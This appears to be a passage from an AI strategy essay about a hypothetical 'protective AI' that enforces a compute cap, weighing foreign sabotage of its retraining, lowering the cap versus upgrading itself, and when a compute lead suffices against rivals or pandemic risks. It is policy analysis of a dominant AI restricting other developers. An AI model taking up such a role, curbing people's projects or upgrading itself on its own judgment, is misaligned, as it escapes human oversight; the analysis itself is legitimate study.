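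Other governments might attack the protective AI before its upgrade is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that could give one country lasting dominance, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. Retraining with 10^28 FLOP in a year takes about 640,000 H100s at 50% utilization, which would be hard to hide. A government that didn't trust the AI's owner would have a strong reason to attack before the retraining ended.

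The protective AI could keep its lead without upgrading itself by lowering the cap. Cutting the cap to a tenth restores as much of the lead as a tenfold increase in the AI's own effective compute. It would then have to stop many more projects, so the choice is between restricting more people and taking more risks with its own alignment by upgrading.

### When a lead is enough

If the protective AI could defeat rivals trained with as much compute as itself, it wouldn't need a cap to protect itself from them. If it needs a wide lead in training compute, the cap matters, because without a cap other developers could soon catch up by spending more. If the largest runs kept growing at the rate Epoch AI found, they would reach 10^28 FLOP in less than two years. Similarly, Scher and Thiergart suggest that the United States might be able to do without an international agreement, at least in the short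 term, if it kept its lead through chip export controls and very secure model weights.

A lead is most likely to be enough against a rival that must outdo the protective AI directly, for instance by breaking into its computers or developing better weapons. Even then, the protective AI needs enough chips, up-to-date algorithms and a margin for surprises. It could also protect software whose owners install fixes promptly.

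A lead is not enough against a rival that can do unacceptable harm without defeating the protective AI. To prevent an engineered pandemic, the protective AI would have to block the attacker's access to materials, catch the attacker in time, or keep the compute cap below the level at which a model can help. The last option brings back the problem of a weakening limit, because that level keeps falling as algorithms improve.
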